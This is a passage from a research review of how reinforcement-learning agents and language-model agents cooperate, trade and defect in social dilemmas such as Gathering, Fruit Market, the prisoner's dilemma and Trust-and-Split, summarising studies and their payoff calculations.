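In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The agents were independent learners trained for 40 million steps with deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates in Q-learning with a neural network.

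Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Where apples were abundant, they mostly left each other alone. Most of the settings that counted as dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Fear arose in these because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

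In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance earns points, and each earns more if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was longer. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others learned to find the prey and wait for the second wolf. Depending on the settings, the measured payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken.

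*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, at every level of scarcity, but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The explanation is that the larger networks were better at learning the harder skill in each world. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, which an agent can do almost without regard to the other. In Wolfpack, coordinating is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table can't show which skill is harder, since both worlds can produce the same prisoner's dilemma. The finding comes from comparing only two network sizes, both tiny by present standards.

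Exchange is more like Wolfpack than Gathering because an agent needs no skill to keep its own goods, while a trade requires both agents to know what to do.

In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily, contrary to the prediction from repeated games that a higher discount factor makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values later apples enough. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 50 steps away is worth 61% of one now, but at 0.9 it is worth 0.5%. The agents' networks also received only the current view of the map, so they had no record of earlier attacks to retaliate for.

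Gathering became a common benchmark, though not always with the same dilemma. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version in which apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so agents can also harm each other by picking too many. Leibo and colleagues had varied the world and the size of the network. Later researchers also changed the learning rule, as in the shaping agents described earlier, which fairly divided the work of cleaning a river.

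Independent learners already struggle because their partners keep changing. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that agents may also have to coordinate what they try in order to discover a joint benefit. Payoff tables leave out this obstacle, which is serious for agents learning to trade.

### Barter without theft

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), also at DeepMind, built a world called Fruit Market for *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Half of its agents are Apple Farmers, who pick apples immediately but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas from a ripe tree. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, the picking odds and rewards are reversed. An agent loses a quarter of a point for each tile it moves, and after 30 steps without food it loses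 1 point per step until it eats.

The designers also let agents trade by posting offers, such as one apple for two bananas. When two agents within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps the goods in a single step, so neither agent can take the other's goods and keep its own. The researchers trained 16 independent agents and placed ten of them in each episode of 1,000 steps.

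The agents quickly learned to trade and earned about 1,000 points each per episode. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, they settled on swapping three apples for three bananas. When one fruit became scarcer, prices mostly moved as economists would expect. On some maps, a few agents became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and carried it to where it was expensive.

The terms of trade did not always follow from the payoffs. Agents traded more when they could also accept a posted offer directly. Although the rules favored neither role, Banana Farmers then earned almost 1,500 points and Apple Farmers just over 1,000. The Banana Farmers had come to post the offers, often asking two apples for one banana, and the Apple Farmers had learned to accept them.

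Johanson and colleagues also tried replacing offers with simpler actions. Some agents could drop fruit on the ground, and others could give it to the nearest player. The agents experimented with these actions a little early on, then stopped using them.

### Swapping by the campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Jack Garbus and Jordan Pollack, four agents learned to trade by putting food down and picking it up. Fruit grows on one side of their world and greens on the other. At every step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it carries, and earns 0.1 points if it has one kind and 1 point if it has both. It also earns points for collecting newly grown food, but not for picking up food that another agent dropped.

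A day lasts 24 steps, long enough to empty one patch. At night, an agent in the dark can lose up to 10 points per step, so all four agents gather around a small campfire and have nothing to do until morning. The environment has no built-in offers or automatic swaps.

The agents foraged by day and waited by the fire at night for about 55,000 training iterations before they began to trade. In four of five runs they formed two pairs, and each pair swapped about 1.5 units of fruit for 1.5 of greens a night, close to the most they could usefully exchange. To trade, the partners stood one cell apart, each dropped half a unit, and they changed places to collect what the other had left.

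The agents move one at a time and can take their own food back, so their exchange is like trading with open bags in small instalments, except that the last instalment is no riskier than the others.

Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent gains about 4.5 points by swapping half a unit and loses 0.5 points if it gives up half a unit and gets nothing back. The swap is therefore roughly a donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 0.5. Greed and fear are both 0.5, and the safer-bet threshold is about 0.18, compared with 0.6 for closed bags. Going by the table, trade should be easy to sustain.

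The agents guarded their food even though they had so little to lose. The researchers took control of each agent in turn and made it try to cheat its partner, either by picking its own food back up after the partner had dropped some or by trying to grab the partner's food without dropping any. In every pair, the partner took its food back in time. Guarding food may help an agent more by giving its partner a reason to offer something than by saving the food itself.

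This skill did not always carry over to new partners. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some of the new pairs traded almost as much as the old ones, but many did not trade at all.

### Theft by outsiders

The same agents were much worse at protecting their food from third parties. The researchers steered an agent from one pair toward the other pair's swap and stole from seven of the eight pairs they tried. Some pairs ignored the outsider. Others would not start trading while it stood next to them, or stopped after the first theft. Garbus and Pollack suggest, though they could not test it, that a pair learns to watch for thieves only if it starts trading well before the other pair does, because agents with their own partner gain more by trading than by stealing.

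In the fifth run, one agent gathered both kinds of food for itself, two shared a fruit patch, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. The agent with the greens learned to drop some of them for one of the fruit gatherers. While that gatherer went to collect them, the agent with the greens traded with the other fruit gatherer without interference.

To check whether the gift mattered, the researchers prevented the agent from dropping it. The fruit gatherer then moved into the space where the other two were trying to trade and blocked them. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, anthropologists' term for letting others take food because defending it would be worse than losing it. The agents couldn't fight or take food that another was carrying, so the loss here was a missed trade. The same behavior appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal amounts of fruit and greens.

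The runs with unequal amounts also suggest how trade can begin. Agents with more food than they could ever eat sometimes dropped a little. They lost nothing by it, so c in the donation game was zero and there was neither greed nor fear. Agents with the scarcer food then began to offer some in return, which gave the others a reason to drop more. The exchange rate settled close to one for one, although one food was 50% more plentiful than the other.

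### Keeping hold until the swap is done

Flynn (2023), in *Learning to Use Money through Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Q-learners could swap safely with changing partners, unlike the campfire partners, who met night after night. This student project at Victoria University of Wellington built on work by Flynn's supervisors, Marcus Frean and Stephen Marsland, who had shown mathematically that a single exchange can be safe if traders can hold on to each other's goods.

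One agent in each pair is hungry and has a drink, and the other is thirsty and has food. They take turns, and each can grab or let go of either item or the other agent. Neither can leave while both are holding the same item or while one agent is holding the other. The agents earn points for leaving with what they need and lose points for taking a long time.

These rules allow a safe swap, which a closed-bag exchange does not. First, each agent takes hold of the other's item while keeping hold of its own. The hungry agent then lets go of the drink, but the thirsty one still can't leave with everything, because both are holding the food. Once the thirsty agent lets go of the food, both have what they want.

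Flynn trained populations of two, four and eight agents. In each population, two agents drawn at random had learned to complete a swap, and the agents' estimates had become more alike during training. Flynn judged success by these signs rather than by a rate of completed swaps, so the results show that the behavior can be learned, but not how reliably.

In a second experiment, one agent in each pair had food and only the other was hungry. Half the population began with a token that had no value except that its owner could keep it for later meetings. An agent that left hungry and without food received a large penalty, and agents could not recognize one another. The agents learned to trade food for tokens in the populations of four and eight, but not in the population of two. Tokens can thus partly replace reputation among strangers, because a seller can use a token to get food later from someone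 else.

### When trade pays but agents miss it

The agents in Fruit Market may have stopped giving fruit away because keeping it earned more, or because they never learned how to get something in return. Suppose an Apple Farmer with one apple meets a Banana Farmer with one banana, and each can give its fruit away or keep it. If both give, each earns 8 points, and if both keep, each earns 1. If only one gives, it earns nothing and the other earns 9. Keeping is strictly dominant, so neither should give in a single meeting, which matches what the agents did. If they met the same partner every time, giving would be the safer choice at any discount factor above 0.22, but the ten players move around freely and may not meet the same partner again.

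Agents cannot cheat in the version with automatic swaps, so any failure to trade there must have another cause. When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty for hunger, trade almost disappeared and the agents earned much less reward, although trading would have benefited them as much as before. The agents ate whatever they picked and had nothing left to offer. They also spent most of their time slowly gathering the fruit they liked best instead of the fruit they could pick quickly. When the researchers kept the penalty off but prevented agents from picking their preferred fruit, trade returned, though it took longer to appear than with the penalty.

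Raising the movement penalty to 1 point per tile also nearly ended trade between agents. With the same penalty, they still traded consistently with a marketplace that stayed in one place and always made the same offer. Trade was therefore still worth moving for, but the agents lacked a partner that already knew how to trade. When two offers had to match exactly, agents hardly traded in 4 of 14 settings, because both had to find the right offer at the same time.

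The learning method mattered as much as the rules. The main experiments used V-MPO. With A2C, an older method used in much of the earlier work on sequential social dilemmas, half of the 16 agents never did better than an agent that stands still and starves, and the population did not learn to trade.

The campfire world shows the same problem. When the maximum night penalty was 3 points instead of 10, agents stayed out late to gather both foods themselves, traded less and earned less in total. Together they could have earned at least as much as agents under the 10-point penalty by following the same routine, since their night penalty was smaller. With no penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they did not need, but others rarely gave anything in return.

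Flynn's agents could not learn to swap with ordinary Q-learning either. In the usual rule, an agent updates its estimate from what happens immediately after its own move, and so misses the effect of its partner's reply. Flynn's version waits until the agent's next turn. If the partner makes n moves in between, the new evidence is

r₀ + δr₁ + … + δⁿrₙ + δⁿ⁺¹ × best Q(s′)

where r₀ to rₙ are the rewards the agent receives before it can act again, and s′ is the situation it then faces. With this change, an agent that lets go of its drink can learn that the partner will then let go of the food.

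## How language-model agents play

The agents in the campfire world needed about 55,000 training iterations to discover trade. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can play closed-bag exchange the first time it reads the rules, because its training text already covers trading, cheating and the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can watch a Q-learner form a strategy from rewards, but a language model already has many strategies, so they study which one a particular description of the game brings out. Calculations without a named source are again this report's own.

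### From prompt to move

A program prompts a language model with the rules, the payoffs and any record of earlier rounds, then reads a move out of the reply. In a repeated game, the program adds the latest moves to the record and sends a new prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during play. The model can answer an empty bag with an empty bag because the theft is in the record, but it keeps no trace of the theft if the program deletes the record. A win of 4 points also reaches the model only as text in the prompt, so it does not automatically make the model more likely to repeat the move, as it would with a Q-learner.

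Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of such players in *CoopEval*. In their prompt for the prisoner's dilemma, they told the model to maximize its own total points and listed the points for each pair of moves. They did not name the game, and they labeled the moves A0 and A1. The model replied with a percentage for each move, and the program drew a move at random with those odds, because language models are bad at randomizing.

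The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each and doubling the results gives 4, 2, 0 and −2, the payoffs of the donation game compared earlier with the two games. Fear is therefore stronger here than in either of those two games.

Experiments with language-model agents test the model and the prompt together, because the same model may respond differently to different instructions. Tewolde and colleagues asked models to get the most points, while other researchers have asked them to imagine being a student or to act selfishly.

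### One-shot play

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open model Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the older GPT-4o from May 2024. They ran every possible match-up three times in each of four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- a trust game, in which an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner while the partner decides whether to share the proceeds
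- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a common pot.

In one-shot play, the newer models defected almost every time in all four games. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. In this prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the overall cooperation rate can be calculated from the average payoff. That rate was about 10%, and GPT-4o accounted for roughly 8 of those 10 percentage points.

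Even GPT-4o's cooperation may not have come from goodwill. In some replies it worked out that one move was better whatever the other player did, then mixed the two moves anyway to "stay unpredictable". The newer models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned trust or the common good, except in a few of Gemini's replies. These models date from 2025, and those their makers have released since may play differently.

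How language models play the traveler's dilemma hints at how they would play Friend or Foe. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Naming $5 is only weakly dominated by naming $4, just as Friend is only weakly dominated by Foe. The newer models mostly named $2, so they would probably choose Foe too. The comparison isn't exact, because a seller who expects the other to name $2 loses $2 by naming anything higher, while a contestant who expects Foe loses nothing by choosing Friend.

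### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Some earlier models cooperated nearly all the time. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with each of six models. Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer.

| Company | Ordinary model: cooperation | Reasoning model: cooperation |
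|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |

The two models in each row may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also changed how a single model reached its decision. In a one-shot, four-player public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by more than half. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Some of the drop to 33% may therefore come from goals stated in the steps rather than from the extra reasoning.

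This may also help explain why GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's study but only about half the time in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, who asked it to think step by step and maximize its own points.

DeepSeek's V3 does not fit the pattern, because it hardly cooperated even without reasoning. It was no longer unusual by the later benchmark, in which Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning on or off, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, and that even models without reasoning have therefore learned to work out the selfish answer.

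Defecting in a one-shot dilemma is correct for a player who wants only points. It would be more worrying if reasoning models also failed to cooperate when cooperating would earn them more points. Li and Shirado tested this with groups of four in a ten-round public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding. Over the rounds, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, and in groups with two of each, cooperation settled below 50%.

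But Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would be repeated, only that "future interactions are uncertain". They did this in case the models had learned in training that cooperation works best in repeated games. A player that doesn't know there will be another round has little reason to cooperate for the sake of one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Tewolde and colleagues, the prompt gave the chance of another round as 80%. Steady cooperation in that game earns 2 points a round, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77 both with and without reasoning, so reasoning did not stop it from cooperating when another round was likely.

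### Keep or send

In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) offered models a trade much like the one in the forest. Two strangers each hold the same sum and simultaneously decide whether to keep it or send it to the other, and any money sent doubles. With ¥100 each, both end up with ¥200 if they both send and ¥100 if they both keep. If only one sends, the sender ends up with nothing and the other with ¥300. In units of ¥100, these are the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before.

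The experiment repeated one in which 162 Japanese students had cooperated less as the stakes rose. Polachek and colleagues therefore asked each model to imagine being a Japanese college student, and did so 400 times per model. Each simulated student played for ¥100, ¥200 and ¥400, with a new partner each time and no news of the results. These are the shares that sent the money:

| Stake | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 |
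|---|---|---|---|
| ¥100 | 53% | 8% | 57% |
| ¥200 | 60% | 9% | 60% |
| ¥400 | 64% | 7% | 65% |

None of the models followed the human pattern. ChatGPT-4 nearly always kept the money, and the other two sent it slightly more often at higher stakes.

Even that slight rise may not be due to the stakes. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, regardless of the sum. Polachek and colleagues used only four of the six possible orders, and in those four the ¥100 game came first twice and last twice but never second. If cooperation fell more from the second game to the third than from the first to the second, that alone would make cooperation look lowest at ¥100. Using all six orders equally would have removed the problem.

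Small changes in wording also mattered. When a second version of the prompt described the same game in terms of "Strategy A" and "Strategy B", ChatGPT-4 kept the money in all of its nearly 1,200 valid replies. ChatGPT-3.5's rate at ¥400 fell from 64% to 47%, while Gemini's rates fell by no more than 5 percentage points at any stake.

Polachek and colleagues spelled out all four outcomes in both versions because the models in earlier trials had miscalculated the payoffs from the rules. A model that sends its money may therefore have misunderstood the game rather than trusted its partner. This is a particular risk with a story like Hofstadter's, where the reader has to work out what each pair of bags is worth.

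### Higher stakes in repeated play

A later experiment avoided the order problem by keeping the stakes fixed within each game. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play 1,800 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players tried to minimize their penalty points. Each got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. Greed is therefore 2 and fear is 4, the reverse of the closed-bag exchange, where greed is twice fear. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

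Overall, the models cooperated more when the penalties were larger, even though multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change which move is best. GPT-4o always defected in about 49% of games at the lowest stakes and about 21% at the highest. Claude's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points over the same range, mostly between the two lower stakes. Mistral Large barely changed.

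The effect of the stakes is real but small compared with the variation from game to game, and it may depend more on how the numbers look than on their value. At the lowest stakes, each player loses 0.2 points for mutual cooperation and 0.6 for mutual defection. A model may treat such fractions as trivial, or handle decimals less well than whole numbers. Either would also explain why the largest change came between multipliers of 0.1 and 1.

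Huynh and colleagues contrast their finding with an evolutionary model in which higher stakes lead almost everyone to defect. But agents in that model copy others more reliably when payoffs differ more. Multiplying the payoffs by ten therefore has the same effect as making the agents ten times as sensitive to success, so the prediction is about faster selection rather than how one player should respond to higher stakes.

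The players knew that every game would last ten rounds. Selfish players would defect from the start, by the backward reasoning described earlier. The models did not, although in most conditions they defected more in the last two rounds. Huynh and colleagues used a classifier trained on simulated games to sort the players' moves into four strategies. About 29% of players matched constant cooperation, 26% constant defection, 24% Pavlov and 21% tit for tat.

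These shares are weak evidence of how the models would play without assigned personalities. The prompts gave half the players a cooperative personality and half a selfish one, which could by itself produce similar shares of constant cooperators and constant defectors. The strategies are also hard to tell apart in ten rounds, because tit for tat, Pavlov and constant cooperation all produce the same moves against a partner who never defects.

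Language also affected play, although it should not matter to a player who considers only the payoffs. Huynh and colleagues ran the game in five languages, with native speakers checking that the translations matched. The share of players who always defected ranged from 22% in English to 30% in Arabic, and cooperation changed most with the stakes in French.

### Which devices make models cooperate

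Models instructed to maximize their own points can still cooperate if the game gives them a reason to. Tewolde and colleagues kept that instruction and added one of four devices to each of their games.

**Repetition** pairs the same players again and again, and each prompt includes the moves of the last three rounds.

Under **Reputation**, each player gets a new partner every round and a record of that partner's recent moves. A fuller version also covers how the partner's past partners had behaved.

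**Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a program with a published plan. In the closed-bag exchange, the program could fill both bags if both traders sign up, and leave an empty bag on a trader's behalf if only that trader signs up. Signing up is then never worse for a trader than acting alone.

**Contracts** move points between players according to what they do. Suppose a trader who leaves an empty bag must give 3 points to the other trader. Cheating an honest partner then earns 4 − 3 = 1 point instead of the 2 from honest trade, and an honest trader who meets a cheat ends up with −1 + 3 = 2. If both cheat, the transfers cancel out and both get 0. Leaving a full bag is therefore better whatever the other trader does, and the same transfer would make Friend the better choice in Friend or Foe with a pot of 4.

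The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect for those who accepted it. The table shows the six models' average payoff, converted from the published figures to a common scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods |
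|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% |
| Repetition | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% |
| Mediation | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% |
| Contracts | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% |

Tewolde and colleagues rank contracts first, with 80% of the possible gain across all four games, followed by mediation with about 70% and repetition with 59%. But much of the lead for contracts comes from the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Repetition does nearly as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the closest of the four to the closed-bag exchange, and it does best in the trust game. Traders who expect to meet again may therefore not need a contract.

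The 77% for repetition in the prisoner's dilemma is also a cooperation rate, for the reason given earlier. It is far higher than the rates that the Q-learners that were earlier compared with people reached at a similar discount factor. The comparison is rough because the payoffs differ. A likely reason for the gap is that a language model does not have to discover retaliation by chance.

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. With these payoffs, cooperation is the safer bet whenever that chance is above 67%, which includes every value they tried, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore the future. Values below 50%, where even permanent retaliation can't sustain cooperation, would be a better test.

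Reputation worked much less well, which matters for agents that trade with strangers. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. In their written reasoning, they expressed doubt about the other player's intentions in 58% of decisions.

Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the fuller record did more harm than good. Their main results support this, but when they varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, each version of the record did best in some cases. The models also cooperated less under reputation when future rounds were more likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

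Mediation fell short mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often declined to use a mediator that would have helped them. The weakness of contracts was that some players gave too much away. Across the four games, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff under contracts, while Claude earned only 56%. A contract can therefore secure cooperation on terms that favor one side, as an extortionate strategy does.

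Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what happens when the mix of models changes over 1,000 steps, with higher-scoring models becoming more common. Without a device to support cooperation, the little cooperation there was almost disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population reached 99% or more of the possible gain, because the models that had undermined cooperation scored lower and dropped out. Competition between users who want the best-performing agent can therefore increase cooperation or destroy it, depending on the rules.

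### Promises without enforcement

A contract in these experiments is a promise that the program enforces. Nothing enforced what finalists on Golden Balls said, but their statements still predicted their choices. Tewolde and colleagues left unenforced talk out of their comparison because it does not change the payoffs, so a player who says "I will leave a full bag" still earns more by leaving an empty one.

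A model that defects because defection earns a higher payoff has no reason to keep an unenforced promise to cooperate. It might keep one anyway, because its training text comes from people who often keep theirs, or because its developers trained it to be honest. The success of contracts doesn't show whether models keep unenforced promises, since a model under a contract keeps its word to avoid the payment for breaking it. A direct test would let two models talk before a single exchange, record what each promised, and compare their choices with those of models that could not talk.

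Researchers have begun to use settings with more conversation. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, gave language-model agents social dilemmas in ordinary language rather than as payoff tables. These settings are closer to real bargaining, but they make it harder to tell whether an agent broke a promise, misunderstood it or never made one.

### Hundreds of agents

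In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game and two other group dilemmas. The agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so unlike traders in a two-player exchange, they could not tell who had cheated them.

The language models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words, then turned each one into a short program that chose the moves. Willis and colleagues asked for half of the strategies to serve the group and half to serve the player, using words such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". A user could read such a program before letting it act, which isn't possible with a model that makes a new decision each round.

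The instructions given to a language model affected cooperation more than the choice of model did. Across all the sequences of moves that opponents could make in a short public goods game, the programs Claude wrote cooperated 68% of the time when it was asked to make them group-minded and 8% when it was asked to make them selfish. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. How honestly an agent trades on someone's behalf may therefore depend largely on how that person words the instructions.

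Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude chosen by users whose agents earned more. In the public goods game, groups of four ended up with 65% of the possible range of total payoffs, and 40% of users still had group-minded agents. In groups of 64, these figures fell to 4% and 11%. Results in the other two games were also much worse in the larger groups.

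Competition had the opposite effect in the repeated games tested by Tewolde and colleagues, where it increased cooperation. One reason for the difference is that an agent in a large anonymous group can punish a cheat only by defecting on everyone. Another is that cheating becomes more profitable as the group grows. In this public goods game, contributing 1 point returns 2/n points to the contributor, where n is the group size, so a contributor loses 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Neither problem arises between two traders who know each other, so the collapse points to a risk in large anonymous markets rather than in closed-bag exchange itself.

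### Are the models reciting a famous puzzle?

The prisoner's dilemma is so well known that a model could have learned the textbook answer, "defect", without understanding why it is right. Tewolde and colleagues hid the names of the games and the moves, but a model could still recognize the familiar payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They report that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training text.

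Familiarity alone can't explain some of Tewolde and colleagues' results. When the games were repeated, the models achieved 89% of the possible gain in the trust game and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the researchers believe they were the first to give AI agents this simultaneous version of the trust game.

The same models changed their answer when the rules changed, which is the best evidence that they were not reciting a memorized one. In one-shot play the newer models almost never cooperated, but when a mediator or a contract was added to the same payoff table, most moves were cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues know of no earlier test of mediation with language models, so the models are unlikely to have memorized an answer to it. The models also had to invent a workable mediator or contract, and in the prisoner's dilemma they usually did. Their behavior in repeated games is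 weaker evidence, because tit for tat is as famous as the prisoner's dilemma and they could have memorized it too.

The sensitivity to wording, order and language also counts against simple recitation, since a memorized answer should not depend on whether a question comes first or third. But it does not show understanding, because a player who understood the payoffs would not be swayed by these things. The results fit a mix of some calculation and habits picked up from text, in proportions that vary between models.

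The stag hunt is a more demanding test because its payoffs make cooperation, not the textbook answer of defection, the best reply to a cooperator. In one-shot stag hunts, the six models averaged only 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better outcome. They may have been repeating the textbook answer or guarding against a partner who might defect.

Friend or Foe would allow a finer test of whether a model calculates its answer or recites it, because the game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. A small consolation prize for choosing Friend against Foe makes Friend the better reply to Foe, and a small fine makes Foe the better reply. When told that the other player will choose Foe, a model that calculates should change its answer between the two versions, while one that recites should choose Foe in both.

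## Training language models to cooperate

The language models in the last section did not learn from their payoffs, but researchers can also update a model's weights according to the payoffs it receives. The model then learns from experience like a Q-learner, except that it starts with habits learned from human text. Training can strengthen or remove a habit of cooperating, depending on what the researchers reward. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

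### How payoffs change a model

One common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. A model plays many games from the same starting point, and the training program compares the payoff from each game with the average of the others. It then makes the model's replies in that game more likely if the payoff was above the average and less likely if it was below. To reduce computation, researchers often train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged.

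Suppose copies of a friendly model play one-shot closed-bag exchange with each other and leave full bags 90% of the time. Leaving a full bag then earns 1.7 points on average and leaving an empty one earns 3.6, for an overall average of 1.89. Training therefore makes both traders more likely to leave empty bags. Every update favors the choice that is earning more, but by the time only 10% of bags are full, the average payoff has fallen to 0.29.

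Repeated play may not prevent defection. Like the naive learners described earlier, a model trained this way gets no credit for teaching its partner to cooperate, so two such models should end up defecting.

### Trust-and-Split

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), tests this in three games. The first is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which makes it a repeated closed-bag exchange. In the second, two players divide hats, books and balls. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation.

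In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both ask for some number of coins at the same moment. A player receives

10 × own request / (10 or the sum of both requests, whichever is larger).

If both ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Both hands and both requests then become public, which exposes any lie before the next round.

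The players earn most by telling the truth and letting the winning hand take everything. Suppose an honest player asks for ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one, while a greedy player always asks for ten. Their average points per round are:

| | Partner honest | Partner greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent honest** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Agent greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

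As in the closed-bag exchange, a player has to rely on something it can't check, here the partner's hand. Giving up the coins in the hope of getting them next time resembles taking turns at the pot in Friend or Foe. But two greedy players still share the coins in this game, while two Foes lose the pot.

The temptation to cheat is also much weaker. Greed and fear are both 2.5, and the payoffs are exactly those of a donation game with a cost of 2.5 and a benefit of 25. The retaliation threshold is 0.1 and the safer-bet threshold is 0.18, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 for closed bags, so patient players should find it easy to cooperate.

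### Ordinary training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, with each model playing against itself. In all three games, every model ended up earning what greedy players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above that level and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, they learned to tell the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin.

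Language models may become less cooperative before anyone trains them on a game. Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on example answers and then on preferences or other rewards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small models before, between and after these steps, in 200-round games against copies of themselves. In a three-player donation game where the models could see the previous 40 rounds, the raw models gave about 54% of the time, the models trained on examples 14%, and the finished models 10%.

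The raw models may have been playing at random rather than choosing to cooperate. Their cooperation rate in this game hardly changed with the value of the gift, and random play would give a rate of 50%. Across six games in *Coopshift*, showing models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 after training on examples and 11 in the finished models. Random play might also help explain why the raw models changed so little, since a model that ignores the record of past rounds would not react to its length.

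Much larger models differ in how selfishly they act, so ordinary training evidently does not make all models selfish. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can collect a small reward or pay to look up a danger that threatens someone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when doing so would leave it slightly better off and never paid when it would end up slightly worse off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where it would lose by paying, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

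### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model using Advantage Alignment, the shaping rule that favors helping a partner after things have gone well and harming it after they have gone badly. In about half of its games, the model played against a stored earlier version of itself. For comparison, they trained other agents with GRPO but rewarded them for the total of both players' payoffs.

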